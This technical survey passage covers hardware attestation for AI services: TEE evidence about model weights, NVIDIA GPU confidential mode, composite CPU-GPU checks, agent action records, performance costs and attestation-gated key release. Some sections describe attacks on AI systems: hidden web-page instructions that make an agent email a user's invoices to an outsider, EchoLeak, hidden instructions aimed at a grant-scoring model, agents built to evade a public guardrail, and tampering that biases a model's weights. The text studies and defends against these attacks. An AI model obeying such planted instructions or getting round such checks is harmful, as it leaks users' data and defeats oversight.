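An auditor who wants to know whether a service runs the model that passed a safety evaluation could proceed as follows:

1. Run the evaluation inside a TEE, which signs the hash of the weights, the test settings and the scores.
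2. Obtain evidence from the live server that includes the hashes of its weights, any adapter, the system prompt and the decoding settings.
3. Compare the two sets of values, and repeat the comparison for signed records of individual answers.

Imamura sketches the main part of this for a secret model behind an open-source server, using a score for resistance to malicious instructions as an example. The comparison fails if the operator compresses the weights to a lower precision, as operators often do to save memory, because this changes the hash completely even if the model behaves almost the same. The auditor should then ask for a new evaluation, since the old one did not cover the compressed model.

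The evaluation is still necessary because a verifier can learn little about the quality of secret weights from their hash. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) demonstrates a version of this problem for cryptographic proofs. A provider commits to the weights of a large model but fills many of them with zeros and simple patterns. The proofs remain valid, even though the provider does only the computation of a much smaller model hidden inside. A TEE that hashed such weights would also report a correct hash.

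Bicakci applies model identity to a public funding agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor proposals to them, but applicants need a way to contest a score. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest with the hashes of the model, rubric, prompt template and runtime, and publishes it in a transparency log. For each proposal, the TEE signs a bundle that contains the model's output, a timestamp, the measurement, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the full model input and the output. If an applicant appeals, an auditor can check that the approved model and rubric were in use, that the agency started from the file the applicant submitted, and that nobody changed the score afterwards.

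Applicants may hide instructions to the model in white text or file metadata, so the agency's clean-up software strips hidden content, flags suspicious phrases and records what it found. Because this software runs outside the TEE, the auditor has to repeat the clean-up to confirm that the agency did not also drop a paragraph that would have helped the applicant.

The design also lets the agency choose among results. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the agency could score a proposal five times and keep the score it preferred, and all five bundles would verify. The measured software would have to enforce one score per proposal to prevent this. The agency also writes the manifest, though Bicakci would rather have an independent body keep it. Nobody has yet built the system or measured its cost.

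### Change after start-up

An exploited server keeps its valid start-up measurement, even in a freshly signed report. Continuing to measure after start-up is a partial remedy. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files as programs inside the VM open them, and extends a register with each hash. A verifier can then notice an unfamiliar program or a library with a known vulnerability. But IMA measures only files, so it may miss an attacker who works entirely in the memory of a running program.

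Control-flow attestation checks the path a program takes through its code. Before deployment, the developer or verifier maps every legitimate jump from one block of code to another. The machine logs the jumps as the program runs, and the verifier compares the log with the map. If an attacker overwrites a return address in memory to redirect a function, the log will contain a jump that is not on the map.

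*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to programs that use a CPU and a GPU together. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, too many to log separately, but it runs them in groups of 32, called warps, whose active threads all execute the same instruction. WarpGuard therefore makes one log entry per warp, which makes the log up to 32 times smaller. Whenever the CPU starts a program on the GPU (a "kernel"), WarpGuard also records the kernel's hash, the place in the CPU code that started it and the number of threads requested.

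The design covers five attacks: hijacking the CPU program, hijacking a kernel, altering a kernel, replacing one approved kernel with another, and changing the number of threads. The CPU and GPU records have to be linked to detect replacement. For example, an attacker could make a robot run an approved but unsuitable model in place of its obstacle detector. Each processor's log would look normal, and only a policy about which kernel belongs at which point in the program would reveal the swap.

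Lindenmeier and colleagues tested a kernel hijack on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other devices. They overflowed a buffer to make the kernel enter a function it should never have run, and the verifier detected the illegal jump. They argue from WarpGuard's design that it would also detect the three attacks on how the CPU starts kernels. The prototype only prints the launch records, so a person has to compare them with the policy. It also collects the CPU's log but doesn't check it.

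Logging only the entry to each function slowed eight image-processing models by 1.9 to 6.9 times, and logging every block slowed them by 15.5 to 120 times. Most of the delay comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the logging code, so tracing circuits in future GPUs could reduce it a lot. Until then, a company running large models in a data centre is unlikely to accept even the smallest of these slowdowns.

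WarpGuard also trusts the operating system and the GPU drivers, a dependence that confidential computing usually tries to avoid. It does not cover GPU code that software generates while running, as the AI framework PyTorch sometimes does, or attacks that change data without changing the execution path, such as editing a system prompt in memory. It might also have missed an intrusion like the one at NEAR AI. Much AI server software is written in Python, and a Python interpreter follows its ordinary paths whatever script it runs, so an attacker's script might run without the interpreter ever leaving the mapped paths.

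### Records and limits for agents

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It plans a step, calls a tool such as a web browser or an email program, reads the result and plans again. Evidence about an agent's software therefore doesn't show what the agent did with those tools, which is much of what its user cares about.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) builds on "action evidence packages", which are signed records of what an agent did, who authorised it and what resulted. The agent's own software writes these records, so an operator who had secretly replaced the model could still produce a correctly signed one. Sokolov proposes having a TPM sign its registers, one of which holds a measurement of the model, together with a hash of the recorded outcome and a fresh nonce.

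Sokolov tested four cases. A good record with a fresh nonce passed. When Sokolov altered the model's register, the signature was valid but the register no longer matched its reference value. An old TPM signature failed the nonce check, and a forged outcome did not match the signed data.

The test ran on a developer's workstation with a software TPM, a program that imitates a TPM chip. The record was made up, and an arbitrary digest stood in for the model. The experiment therefore shows that the messages are compatible, but it provides no evidence about real hardware or a real agent. A physical TPM would add a hardware key, but the verifier would still have to trust the agent's software to record every action truthfully.

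*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks agents' actions as they happen on shared scientific computers, where an agent inherits all its user's permissions. AEGIS gives each agent a profile based on its job. The profile lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use and how much data it may send. A monitor in the operating system's kernel observes the agent's requests to open files, start programs and use the network. Every second, the monitor sends a signed summary to a verifier, which can slow, suspend or end the job. The verifier also compares agents with one another to catch cases where one leaves data in a shared folder and another sends it out.

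On a server with an AMD EPYC processor, AEGIS detected four kinds of attack in all three trials of each, typically after half a second. The attacks had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes by then, but they involved only small amounts of data. At 10 gigabits per second, an agent could send about 600 megabytes in half a second. In a separate simulated test, AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 legitimate actions, which is too few to predict the false-alarm rate on a busy system.

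AEGIS can only enforce the profile it is given, so an attack that stays within an overly permissive profile looks like normal work. It also detects a violation after the first step instead of blocking it. Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, the monitor and the job scheduler are trustworthy, so the signed summaries don't protect an outsider against a dishonest operator the way evidence from a TEE is meant to.

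Neither system can show that a permitted action was what the user wanted.

### A malicious instruction in a web page

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare suppliers' prices online and email the results to a colleague. The agent can read the user's invoices and send email. One supplier's page contains hidden text telling the agent to send the invoices to another address, and the agent does so.

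Every measurement in this case can be correct. The server runs the approved code, with the approved weights and system prompt. Nobody has hijacked its control flow, because the program is meant to read text and choose the next step. An action evidence package would accurately record an email sent by an authorised agent on an attested machine. AEGIS would flag the action if the profile limited the agent to particular recipients or files, but not if the job allowed it to read invoices and email anyone.

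*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) attributes the problem to the way data can steer an agent's decisions, whereas the developer's code determines the decisions of ordinary software. It cites EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without any action by the user. Keeping the operator out of the machine's memory does not prevent such a leak, because the agent itself sends the data out.

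Attestation can still prove that a safeguard ran. KNOX signs a statement that the system evaluated every applicable rule before a tool ran, and that all of them passed. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) do something similar for a guardrail, a filter that checks an agent's inputs and responses. They ran an agent in an AWS Nitro Enclave, an isolated environment that relies on Amazon's hypervisor. The measurement covers the public guardrail and the program around it, while the developer's agent stays secret and unmeasured. Responses took about 25% to 38% longer to generate than on an ordinary server.

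Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their proof as a proof of safety, for two reasons. In their tests, one of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent to evade it.

A rule that doesn't depend on a model's judgement would work better here. The measured program around the agent could hold the email password itself and send messages to a new address only after the user confirms the address and attachments on their own device. The user's software could verify that program before handing over the password, and no text on a web page could change the rule. The rule would still fail if the user approved a message without reading it.

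## Attested compute: processors and accelerators

For a large model, a claim of attested compute has to cover a CPU and one or more GPUs, each of which produces its own evidence. The verifier has to check each chip's evidence and confirm that the pieces belong together.

### Why the processor's evidence is not enough

A confidential VM's report covers the VM's software and the processor that isolates it. The protection extends only to the processor and the VM's encrypted memory. This is enough for disks and network cards, which only store or transmit data, because the VM encrypts whatever it sends them and they never need the key. A GPU, however, has to compute on the data, so the weights, the prompt and the activations (the model's intermediate results) are in plaintext in the GPU's own memory while it works.

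Suppose an operator attaches an ordinary GPU to an approved confidential VM. The VM's report passes all six checks in the earlier worked example, and the model owner releases the key to the weights. The VM decrypts the weights and copies them to the GPU over PCIe, the link between a processor and its devices. A host administrator can then read the weights from the GPU's memory through an address window that the GPU exposes on that link.

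NVIDIA's confidential mode is meant to close this gap. The company keeps most of the firmware secret, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the design from the open-source drivers, intercepted messages and NVIDIA's patents. Some of its description of the GPU's internals is therefore inference. The tests used a single H100 GPU attached to an AMD SEV-SNP machine.

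### How a GPU enters confidential mode

The GPU has several small controllers that run its security firmware. The most important here is the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU and receives commands from the driver in the VM. Start-up goes roughly as follows:

1. **Secure boot.** Read-only code in the GPU checks the signature on the first controller's firmware. On some boards a separate security chip checks it too. That controller then checks the GSP's firmware, which the driver supplies through unprotected memory. The host could alter the firmware on the way, but the altered copy would no longer carry a valid NVIDIA signature.
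2. **Session keys.** The driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions with them. On an H100 they derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for different engines, directions and privilege levels.
3. **Firewall.** The GPU blocks the host from most of its control registers and from a protected region that takes up most of its memory.
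4. **Attestation.** Software in the VM sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report of its firmware and configuration.
5. **Ready state.** If the report passes, the user can switch the GPU to a state in which it accepts work.

The signing key in step 4 resembles AMD's versioned key. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU at the factory. At start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, and the identity key signs the certificate for it. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked.

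The NVIDIA GPU's attestation report has 64 measurement records. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions, and compares them with the records. NVIDIA makes the chip, certifies its key, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. The firmware is closed-source, so outsiders can't rebuild it to check the reference values.

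Software in the VM carries out the last step, so a carelessly built VM image could set the GPU to ready without checking the report. The VM's own measurement therefore has to cover that software.

To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read all 16 megabytes of the H100's register space from the host, four bytes at a time. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, and the team asked the company to explain why the host needs access to these fields.

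### Moving data over PCIe

The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, and the VM cannot write directly to the GPU's protected region, so they exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can also read. The VM encrypts a block of data and puts it in the buffer. The GPU fetches the block, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it inside the protected region. Results go back the same way. Both sides advance a counter with every message, so an old block fails the check if the host replays it.

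NVIDIA added this protection to a large body of existing software, which sends data to the GPU along several different paths. Gu and colleagues examined six and found gaps in most of them:

| Path | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Contents encrypted, but headers and queue positions in plaintext |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Transfer time reveals something about size |
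| Reports of memory faults | Contents encrypted, but the host can see when a new fault arrives |
| Shared CPU and GPU addressing | Some queue pointers and completion signals unprotected |
| Erasing freed memory | Commands signed but readable; completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform | Closed source, so protection unconfirmed |

The first gap is the easiest to exploit. The first entry in the command queue's address table is the table's own address, so an attacker on the host can scan memory page by page for one that starts with its own address, then follow the table to every command. The attacker can't read the commands but can watch their timing and guess some of their types. By changing the queue positions, the attacker might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. In the shared-addressing path, an attacker could point the GPU at a forged list of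 commands, but the GPU should reject it because it lacks a valid signature.

None of these experiments recovered a prompt or a weight, but prompts and weights mostly travel along the CUDA path, which the team could not inspect. They saw the CUDA driver fetch the right keys and inferred that it uses them. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommended also encrypting the headers and queue data.

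GPU memory depends on access control and packaging for protection. The memory chips share a package with the processor, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the package to probe the memory.

### Traffic between GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange activations over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and through switch chips called NVSwitches. The first software for the confidential H100 allowed only one GPU per VM. A later mode, Protected PCIe, allows several but encrypts only the PCIe traffic. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted for performance reasons and planned to encrypt it in Blackwell, its next generation of chips. The B200, a Blackwell GPU, now has NVLink encryption.

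Two eight-GPU servers can both run in a "confidential" mode but protect different things. If one uses H100s, someone who tapped its NVLink connections or switches could read activations in plaintext. A customer concerned about this attack needs a policy that requires a specific GPU generation and mode, as well as a valid NVIDIA signature.

### Two genuine reports from different machines

Composite attestation means checking evidence from several components together. The hard case is two genuine reports that come from different machines.

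Suppose an operator runs the approved VM on server A, which has an ordinary GPU, and also has server B, whose GPU is in confidential mode. The verifier sends a nonce, which the operator uses to get a CPU report from A and a GPU report from B. Both reports have valid signatures, acceptable measurements and the right nonce, yet the prompts will go to the unprotected GPU in server A.

NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* makes one verifier responsible for validating "CPU, GPU, guest, firmware, nonce, and policy evidence." If the verifier checks each item separately, an operator can pass by pairing valid evidence from an approved VM with a valid report from a GPU that the VM isn't using. The verifier therefore also needs proof that the VM is sending its data to the GPU that signed the report.

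The VM can supply that proof in three steps. First, its driver opens an SPDM session in which the GPU signs the handshake, so the driver knows which GPU holds the session keys. Then the VM obtains the GPU's evidence $E$ and checks that it comes from that same GPU. Finally, the VM includes a hash of the evidence in its own CPU report, by extending the formula from the worked example:

$$D = \text{SHA-512}(n \,\|\, pk \,\|\, H(E))$$

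The verifier can rely on the hash only because the CPU report also includes a measurement of the VM's software, and the verifier knows that this software reports only the GPU it has a session with. Without this check, a malicious VM could hash a report from server B, and the verifier would accept it.

The attack works only when one GPU signs the report and a different one receives the data, so the GPU's physical location matters less. If the operator relayed the whole session from the VM on A to the GPU on B, the VM would encrypt its data for B's GPU, which is in confidential mode. The service would be slow, but the operator would learn no more than if that GPU were in server A.

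This arrangement makes the GPU's evidence depend on the CPU's. An attacker with a stolen CPU signing key (see the section on physical attacks) could write any value of $D$ and attach a genuine GPU report from anywhere. A VM with several GPUs also has to repeat the check for each one, or an unchecked GPU could share the work with the attested ones.

### Adding the application, and the time it takes

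Administrators can still have access to an approved VM. Many operators manage their machines with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, and a Kubernetes administrator can often open a command line inside a confidential VM. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives secrets only to a particular program, not to the whole VM.

When the VM starts, a module in its kernel calls the driver to attest the GPU. The VM sends both reports to an attestation service, which runs in its own TEE so that the user can check it first. If the reports match the user's policy, the service gives the module a signing key. The module then measures the AI program and signs the result, and the service releases the decryption keys to that program. The system also disables memory dumps in the VM so the administrator cannot copy the keys out of the program's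 memory.

In 100 trials on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H200 GPU, attesting the VM and the GPU took 1.16 seconds on average. Attesting the program took another 0.015 seconds, or 1.27% more. The standard deviation of this added time was ten times its mean, so the overhead can only be estimated as around 1%. The conditions were also favorable, because the verifier ran on the same host with Intel's certificates already cached, the test program did nothing except exit, and the researchers supplied the module's signing key by hand. They had to skip Intel's signature check because the test machine was a pre-production model, and their verifier did not recognize all of the H200's measurements.

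The 1.16 seconds is much longer than the few milliseconds that Garcia-Tobin and Knight give for producing and verifying a report. The delay hardly matters for a server that attests once at startup and then runs for days, but it would be serious for a service that ran a new GPU attestation for every chat message.

### Direct device assignment

With staging buffers, the VM must encrypt every transfer in software, and programmers must make sure they cover every path. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) would let a confidential VM accept a device into its trusted environment and give the device direct access to the VM's private memory. SPDM authenticates the device, and a companion standard encrypts the PCIe link in hardware.

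Trusted software on the processor's side first contacts a security manager inside the device, checks the device's identity and measurements, and passes the evidence to the VM, which makes the final decision. If the VM accepts the device, the hardware that controls devices' memory access lets it reach the VM's private memory. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. Both would help with mismatched reports, because the processor's own trusted components would identify the device at the other end of the link.

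Direct access also increases the damage a compromised device can do. Under TDISP, a GPU with compromised firmware could read any private memory the VM had opened to it, whereas with staging buffers it receives only what the driver sends.

NVIDIA's GPUs did not use TDISP as of mid-2026. Gu and colleagues cite NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 590, under which both the H100 generation and Blackwell still depended on staging buffers. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for encrypting the PCIe link and authenticating devices. Asad and Grunseid wrote in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (June 2026) that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their B200 system.

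### Other accelerators and whole racks

Chip makers that design protection into an accelerator from the start can avoid some of NVIDIA's compatibility problems. Graphcore's design for its IPU, an AI chip, kept models and data encrypted everywhere outside the chip, so users did not have to trust the host processor.

In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on TPUs in what the company calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. Google designs the chip, operates the machine and owns the model, so evidence signed under a Google key offers users much less protection from Google itself than evidence signed under a key certified by a separate chip maker. It could still help protect them from an intruder or a rogue employee.

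NVIDIA's newest systems connect a whole rack of GPUs over NVLink. In January 2026 the company announced that Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, would extend confidential computing across all of them and the links between them. The verifier has more to check in a larger rack. Under the scheme that Gu and colleagues outline for protecting transfers between GPUs, each pair of GPUs needs its own key, so eight GPUs need 28 keys and 72 GPUs need 2,556. A policy also has to specify which GPUs belong to which customer, since a rack may serve several.

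### The host beneath the workload

The evidence described so far covers the workload: the VM, its software and the GPUs it uses. It largely leaves out the host, which includes the hypervisor, the firmware of drives and network cards, and the baseboard management controller (BMC). The BMC is a separate computer on the server's main board that lets staff restart the machine and update its firmware remotely, even when the server is off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits.

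In October 2026 the firmware security company Eclypsium published a demonstration it had carried out with NVIDIA. Garland (2026) writes in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that a compromise of the infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without being detected by traditional security controls. The report explains that a sufficiently privileged component can alter the weights, adapters or system prompt in memory "after the normal verification steps have completed" (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots*, 2026). In one example the researchers altered the weights, and the file on disk would still have the correct hash.

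The effects of tampering with AI infrastructure could be hard to notice. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes a report's warning that a small change could bias a model toward weakening certificate checks or choosing an unsafe software dependency. If the model writes code, the flaw would spread into other companies' products.

An attack of this kind needs write access to the memory that holds the model, which the operating system and some of the firmware have on an ordinary server. Confidential mode is designed to remove that access. NVIDIA's threat model assumes that the attacker controls the host's boot firmware and operating system, can reach the GPU through the BMC, and may try to install altered GPU firmware. An attacker with the same control of the host would still have to get past the VM's memory encryption and the GPU's firewall.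 The demonstration is a good reason for customers to insist on workload attestation, even for models that handle nothing secret.

Host attestation is also useful. Confidential mode doesn't protect availability, so a compromised BMC can still shut down a service. Many attacks on TEEs start with control of the host, which also exposes the unencrypted headers and timing described above. The usual tools are a TPM for the boot firmware and operating system, and SPDM for individual devices.

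The operator is in the best position to check this evidence because it knows which firmware its staff installed. The evidence is less useful to customers, few of whom could judge the dozens of firmware versions in it. A TPM's report on a clean host also doesn't prove that a customer's VM is running on that host, which is another instance of mismatched reports.

### Measured costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the most detailed of the recent measurements, on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor that benefits if confidential computing appears to add little overhead. But they compared each workload with and without protection on the same machine and disks, and they published the unfavorable results too.

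| Study | GPU and workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, tuned software | Under 1% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, one large model | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | Steps 10–13% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, untuned software | 34–39% of throughput |
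| Wang and colleagues | One H100, two models | 15–17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, small model | 35–63% |

The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), a study by Mozilla's Anonym on a rented Google Cloud machine. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, calculated as a share of ordinary throughput, as in the B200 study. The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the loss by confidential throughput instead. The average time to first token was also 22% and 28% longer, respectively.

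In confidential mode, the larger model's throughput levelled off at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress. On the ordinary machine, it kept rising until 40 requests were in progress and reached 1.01 per second. An operator who tested only under light load could therefore buy too few GPUs. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a first guess. They did not measure what caused the slowdown, and they ran the machine with Secure Boot off, so it was not fully secured.

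Schambach and colleagues found that confidential mode on the H200 cut throughput by 62.8% at the smallest batch size and by 35.0% with 64 simultaneous requests. They used an 8-billion-parameter model with short prompts and answers, which require little GPU computation, so communication overhead takes up a larger share of the total time.

### Where the time goes

GPU computation runs at almost the same speed in confidential mode, and power use doesn't rise. The delays come from communication, particularly between the CPU and the GPU. Every time the CPU submits a GPU program, or kernel, the command has to cross an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on.

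They then built a test program that imitates a language model generating one token for each of eight users, which takes about 181 submissions. They propose a simple formula for the added time, the number of submissions multiplied by 12 microseconds. For this program it gives

$$181 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} = 2{,}172\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.2\ \text{ms}$$

The measured times were 2,644 microseconds without protection and 6,358 with it, a gap of 3.7 milliseconds, and the formula leaves about 40% of that gap unexplained. The gap works out to roughly 20 microseconds for each of the 181 submissions. The same study measured about 31 microseconds per submission when all eight GPUs were in confidential mode, and it recommends treating 12 as a minimum. The formula does better for vLLM, a widely used serving program, where a gap of 2.28 milliseconds fits about 185 submissions. The formula seems to capture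 a real cause of the slowdown but not to predict its size reliably.

Programs can reduce the penalty by submitting work to the GPU less often. CUDA graphs let a program record a sequence of kernels once and then replay it with a single command. When the test program did this, the penalty fell from 141% to under 4%. Real serving programs usually record only parts of the sequence, so their penalty falls less.

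Sending each new token from the GPU back to the CPU also causes a delay. Serving programs normally prepare the next step during this copy, but in confidential mode they have to wait for it. With 64 concurrent requests on an unmodified version of SGLang, Qwen3-8B's throughput fell 39%, from 11,137 tokens per second to 6,805, and GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. This delay is the source of the 34–39% in the table.

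Asad and Grunseid removed most of this loss by moving the copy to a separate thread. The "under 1%" result comes from this modified software, but also from a larger model, with 72 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. Larger models spend longer on each step, so a fixed delay slows them proportionally less. The same modified setup had a median loss of 1.2% across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, and a worst-case loss of 6.5%.

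Bulk copies over encrypted PCIe run at about 10 gigabytes per second, because one CPU core does the encryption for each GPU and adding threads doesn't help. In another test in the study, the rate was 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 without protection. At these speeds, loading 120 gigabytes of weights would take about 12 to 34 seconds instead of a little over two. This is tolerable once at start-up, but it would slow a service that often swaps models or keeps part of a model in the CPU's memory.

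With several GPUs, encrypted NVLink adds overhead that software can't remove. It reduced the bandwidth of direct copies by 11–18% and raised the delay for small messages from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. In an all-reduce, an operation in which GPUs combine their partial results, throughput fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a drop of 16% (the paper reports it as 10%).

How much this matters depends on how often the GPUs communicate. Under tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across GPUs, they perform all-reduces at every layer. MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, lost about 3% when split across eight GPUs and 1.5% across four. Four GPUs also delivered 94% as many tokens as eight, so using eight added little output for this model.

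Those two figures assume prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. Most of the encrypted traffic that users wait for occurs while the GPUs process the prompt, so a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was 14.4%. A service that classifies documents with one-word answers should therefore plan for a loss of more than 3%.

Training requires a lot of communication between GPUs, and the study attributes the entire training slowdown to it. The slowdown was 10–13% in two of the three training setups. In the third, which used a lower-precision number format called FP8, each step took 24% longer, because faster arithmetic makes communication a larger share of the total time.

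### Functions that stop working

Confidential mode also disables some functions that engineers rely on. NVIDIA's profiling tools can't trace individual kernels, since a detailed trace could leak what is in protected memory. The GPU's usual event timers return unusable values, to prevent attacks that infer secrets from timing. This can slow a model down, because some programs time several versions of a kernel to choose the fastest, and without valid timings they may choose a slower one. Asad and Grunseid had to switch their program to a different clock.

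Multicast through NVSwitch, which sends one GPU's data to several others at once, is also blocked, and programs that use it need a slower substitute. Direct transfers between a GPU and a network card are blocked as well, so data bound for another server has to pass through the CPU's memory and the encrypted PCIe path.

Measuring individual submissions in the study required turning on the GPU's debug mode, and the throughput results exclude those runs. An engineer diagnosing a slow production server will be tempted to turn on debug mode too. The customer's policy should refuse a GPU in debug mode, just as it refuses a VM that allows debugging.

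## Attested storage: weights, checkpoints and user data

The processor's memory encryption and the GPU's firewall do not protect a model's weights, its checkpoints (copies saved during training) or an assistant's records about its users while they are on disk. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hostile operator can read a confidential VM's disk, corrupt it, or replace its contents with an older copy.

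### Three claims about stored data

"Attested storage" can refer to any of three claims, which meet different threats.

| Claim | Threat it meets | Threat it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Only an attested machine can get the key | An operator or thief copies the disk | Somebody puts back an older encrypted copy |
| The data matches a measured hash | Somebody alters or replaces the data | Anyone can read the data unless it is also encrypted |
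| The drive runs known firmware | Somebody has tampered with the drive | The host's own software reads or changes the data |

None of these checks shows that the data was right to begin with. If an engineer plants a back door in a model before its owner encrypts and hashes the weights, every later check will still pass.

A drive can attest its firmware with SPDM, the protocol that authenticates GPUs. TDISP builds on SPDM and would give a device direct access to a VM's private memory, but Sommer and colleagues note that it does not protect data once the drive has written it. Protecting stored data requires encryption by the VM or the drive. A self-encrypting drive gives plaintext to whichever computer unlocks it, so it protects against someone who steals the drive but not against the server's operator.

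If the VM encrypts everything before sending it out, the drive receives only ciphertext and its firmware matters much less, but a malicious drive can still attack the driver. An NVMe drive, the usual kind in servers, reports each finished request by number, and the driver uses that number to find the request in its table. A forged number could make the driver read memory outside the table. Sommer and colleagues added a range check to SPDK, a widely used storage library, and moved the driver's private records out of the memory that the drive can reach.

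Drive attestation still helps an operator catch a counterfeit or tampered drive before it destroys data. Control of the keys and hashes matters more to a model owner or user who distrusts the operator.

### From the owner's key to the GPU

Suppose a company has spent millions of dollars training a model with 400 GB of weights and wants to license it to a hospital that runs its own servers. If the hospital gets the plain weights, it can copy them and stop paying. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system for this case, from the vendor that employs Asad and Grunseid. In outline, the weights travel as follows:

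1. The company encrypts the weights with a random key and sends the hospital the encrypted volume. It doesn't matter who copies the volume.
2. The company gives the key, with a release policy, to a key broker.
3. The hospital starts the approved confidential VM, which checks its GPU and sends evidence to the broker.
4. If the evidence satisfies the policy, the broker sends the weights key, encrypted to the VM's public key as in the earlier worked example.
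5. The VM recovers the weights key in its protected memory and uses it to decrypt the volume as it reads it.
6. The VM encrypts the weights again for the trip over PCIe, and the GPU decrypts them in its own protected memory.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the same order of events, with decryption only inside the TEE and only after attestation.

*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026) divides the broker's work between two systems. The report, NIST IR 8320E, is a draft from the US standards agency that was open for comment until July 2026. In the report's example, the VM obtains a signed token from Intel's Trust Authority and forwards it to Intel's Key Broker Service. If the token satisfies the broker's policy, the broker requests the weights key from a separate key management system, which applies its own policy. The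 broker then encrypts the weights key with a fresh symmetric key, which it can in turn encrypt with the VM's public key.

With two independent policies, an attacker who loosens only one still can't get the key, provided different people administer the two systems. But the broker handles the weights key on its way to the VM, so a compromised broker could keep a copy of every key it releases.

NVIDIA asks that the broker record each request as a release, a denial or a dependency error, along with the key's identifier and the policy version. A dependency error means the broker could not reach something it needs, such as the verifier. Staff who mistake this error for a denial may loosen the policy to restore service when they only needed to restart the verifier.

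### What the policy has to require

Bartock and colleagues write that a release policy may require an approved version of the model, up-to-date TEE firmware and verified hardware. If the model runs on GPUs, the policy should also require that every GPU is in confidential mode, that each GPU's evidence is tied to the VM that uses it, and that debugging is disabled everywhere.

The sample policy in the draft requires much less. It specifies Intel TDX and sets the option that enforces up-to-date firmware to "false", although the accompanying text says the firmware must be current. It contains no software measurement. If someone used it unchanged in production, the broker would accept any software in a genuine TDX VM, including a program written to export the weights. The key management system's policy would then be the only remaining barrier.

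The example is a demonstration, and Bartock and colleagues warn against some of its shortcuts, such as keeping passwords in an unencrypted file. Its small model estimates diabetes risk from eight numbers about a patient and runs without a GPU. Still, engineers tend to copy sample policies, and this mistake would produce no error message.

The policy also needs a way to identify the program making the request. The draft lists machine identity among its keywords and is partly aimed at people who manage such identities, but it makes no separate recommendations about them. Its workflow identifies a machine by its evidence, which consists of measurements and a platform identifier, rather than by a name assigned by an administrator.

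A node's launch measurement can be too coarse a basis for releasing keys. Confidential AI runs Kubernetes with a confidential VM as each node, and one node can run many customers' containers. The measurement covers only what was there at launch, so two containers that start later have identical evidence. If a policy checked only this measurement, any program on an approved node could fetch another program's key.

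Kubernetes' central control software normally assigns each program an identity. Confidential AI treats that software as hostile, because whoever controls it could assign a false identity. Trusted software inside the node must therefore identify the container requesting a key. The key-release policy covers both the container image and its start-up arguments, so a copy of the approved image started with different arguments gets the encrypted volume but not the key. The arguments matter because a single option might turn on logging of every prompt.

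### Brokered keys and sealed keys

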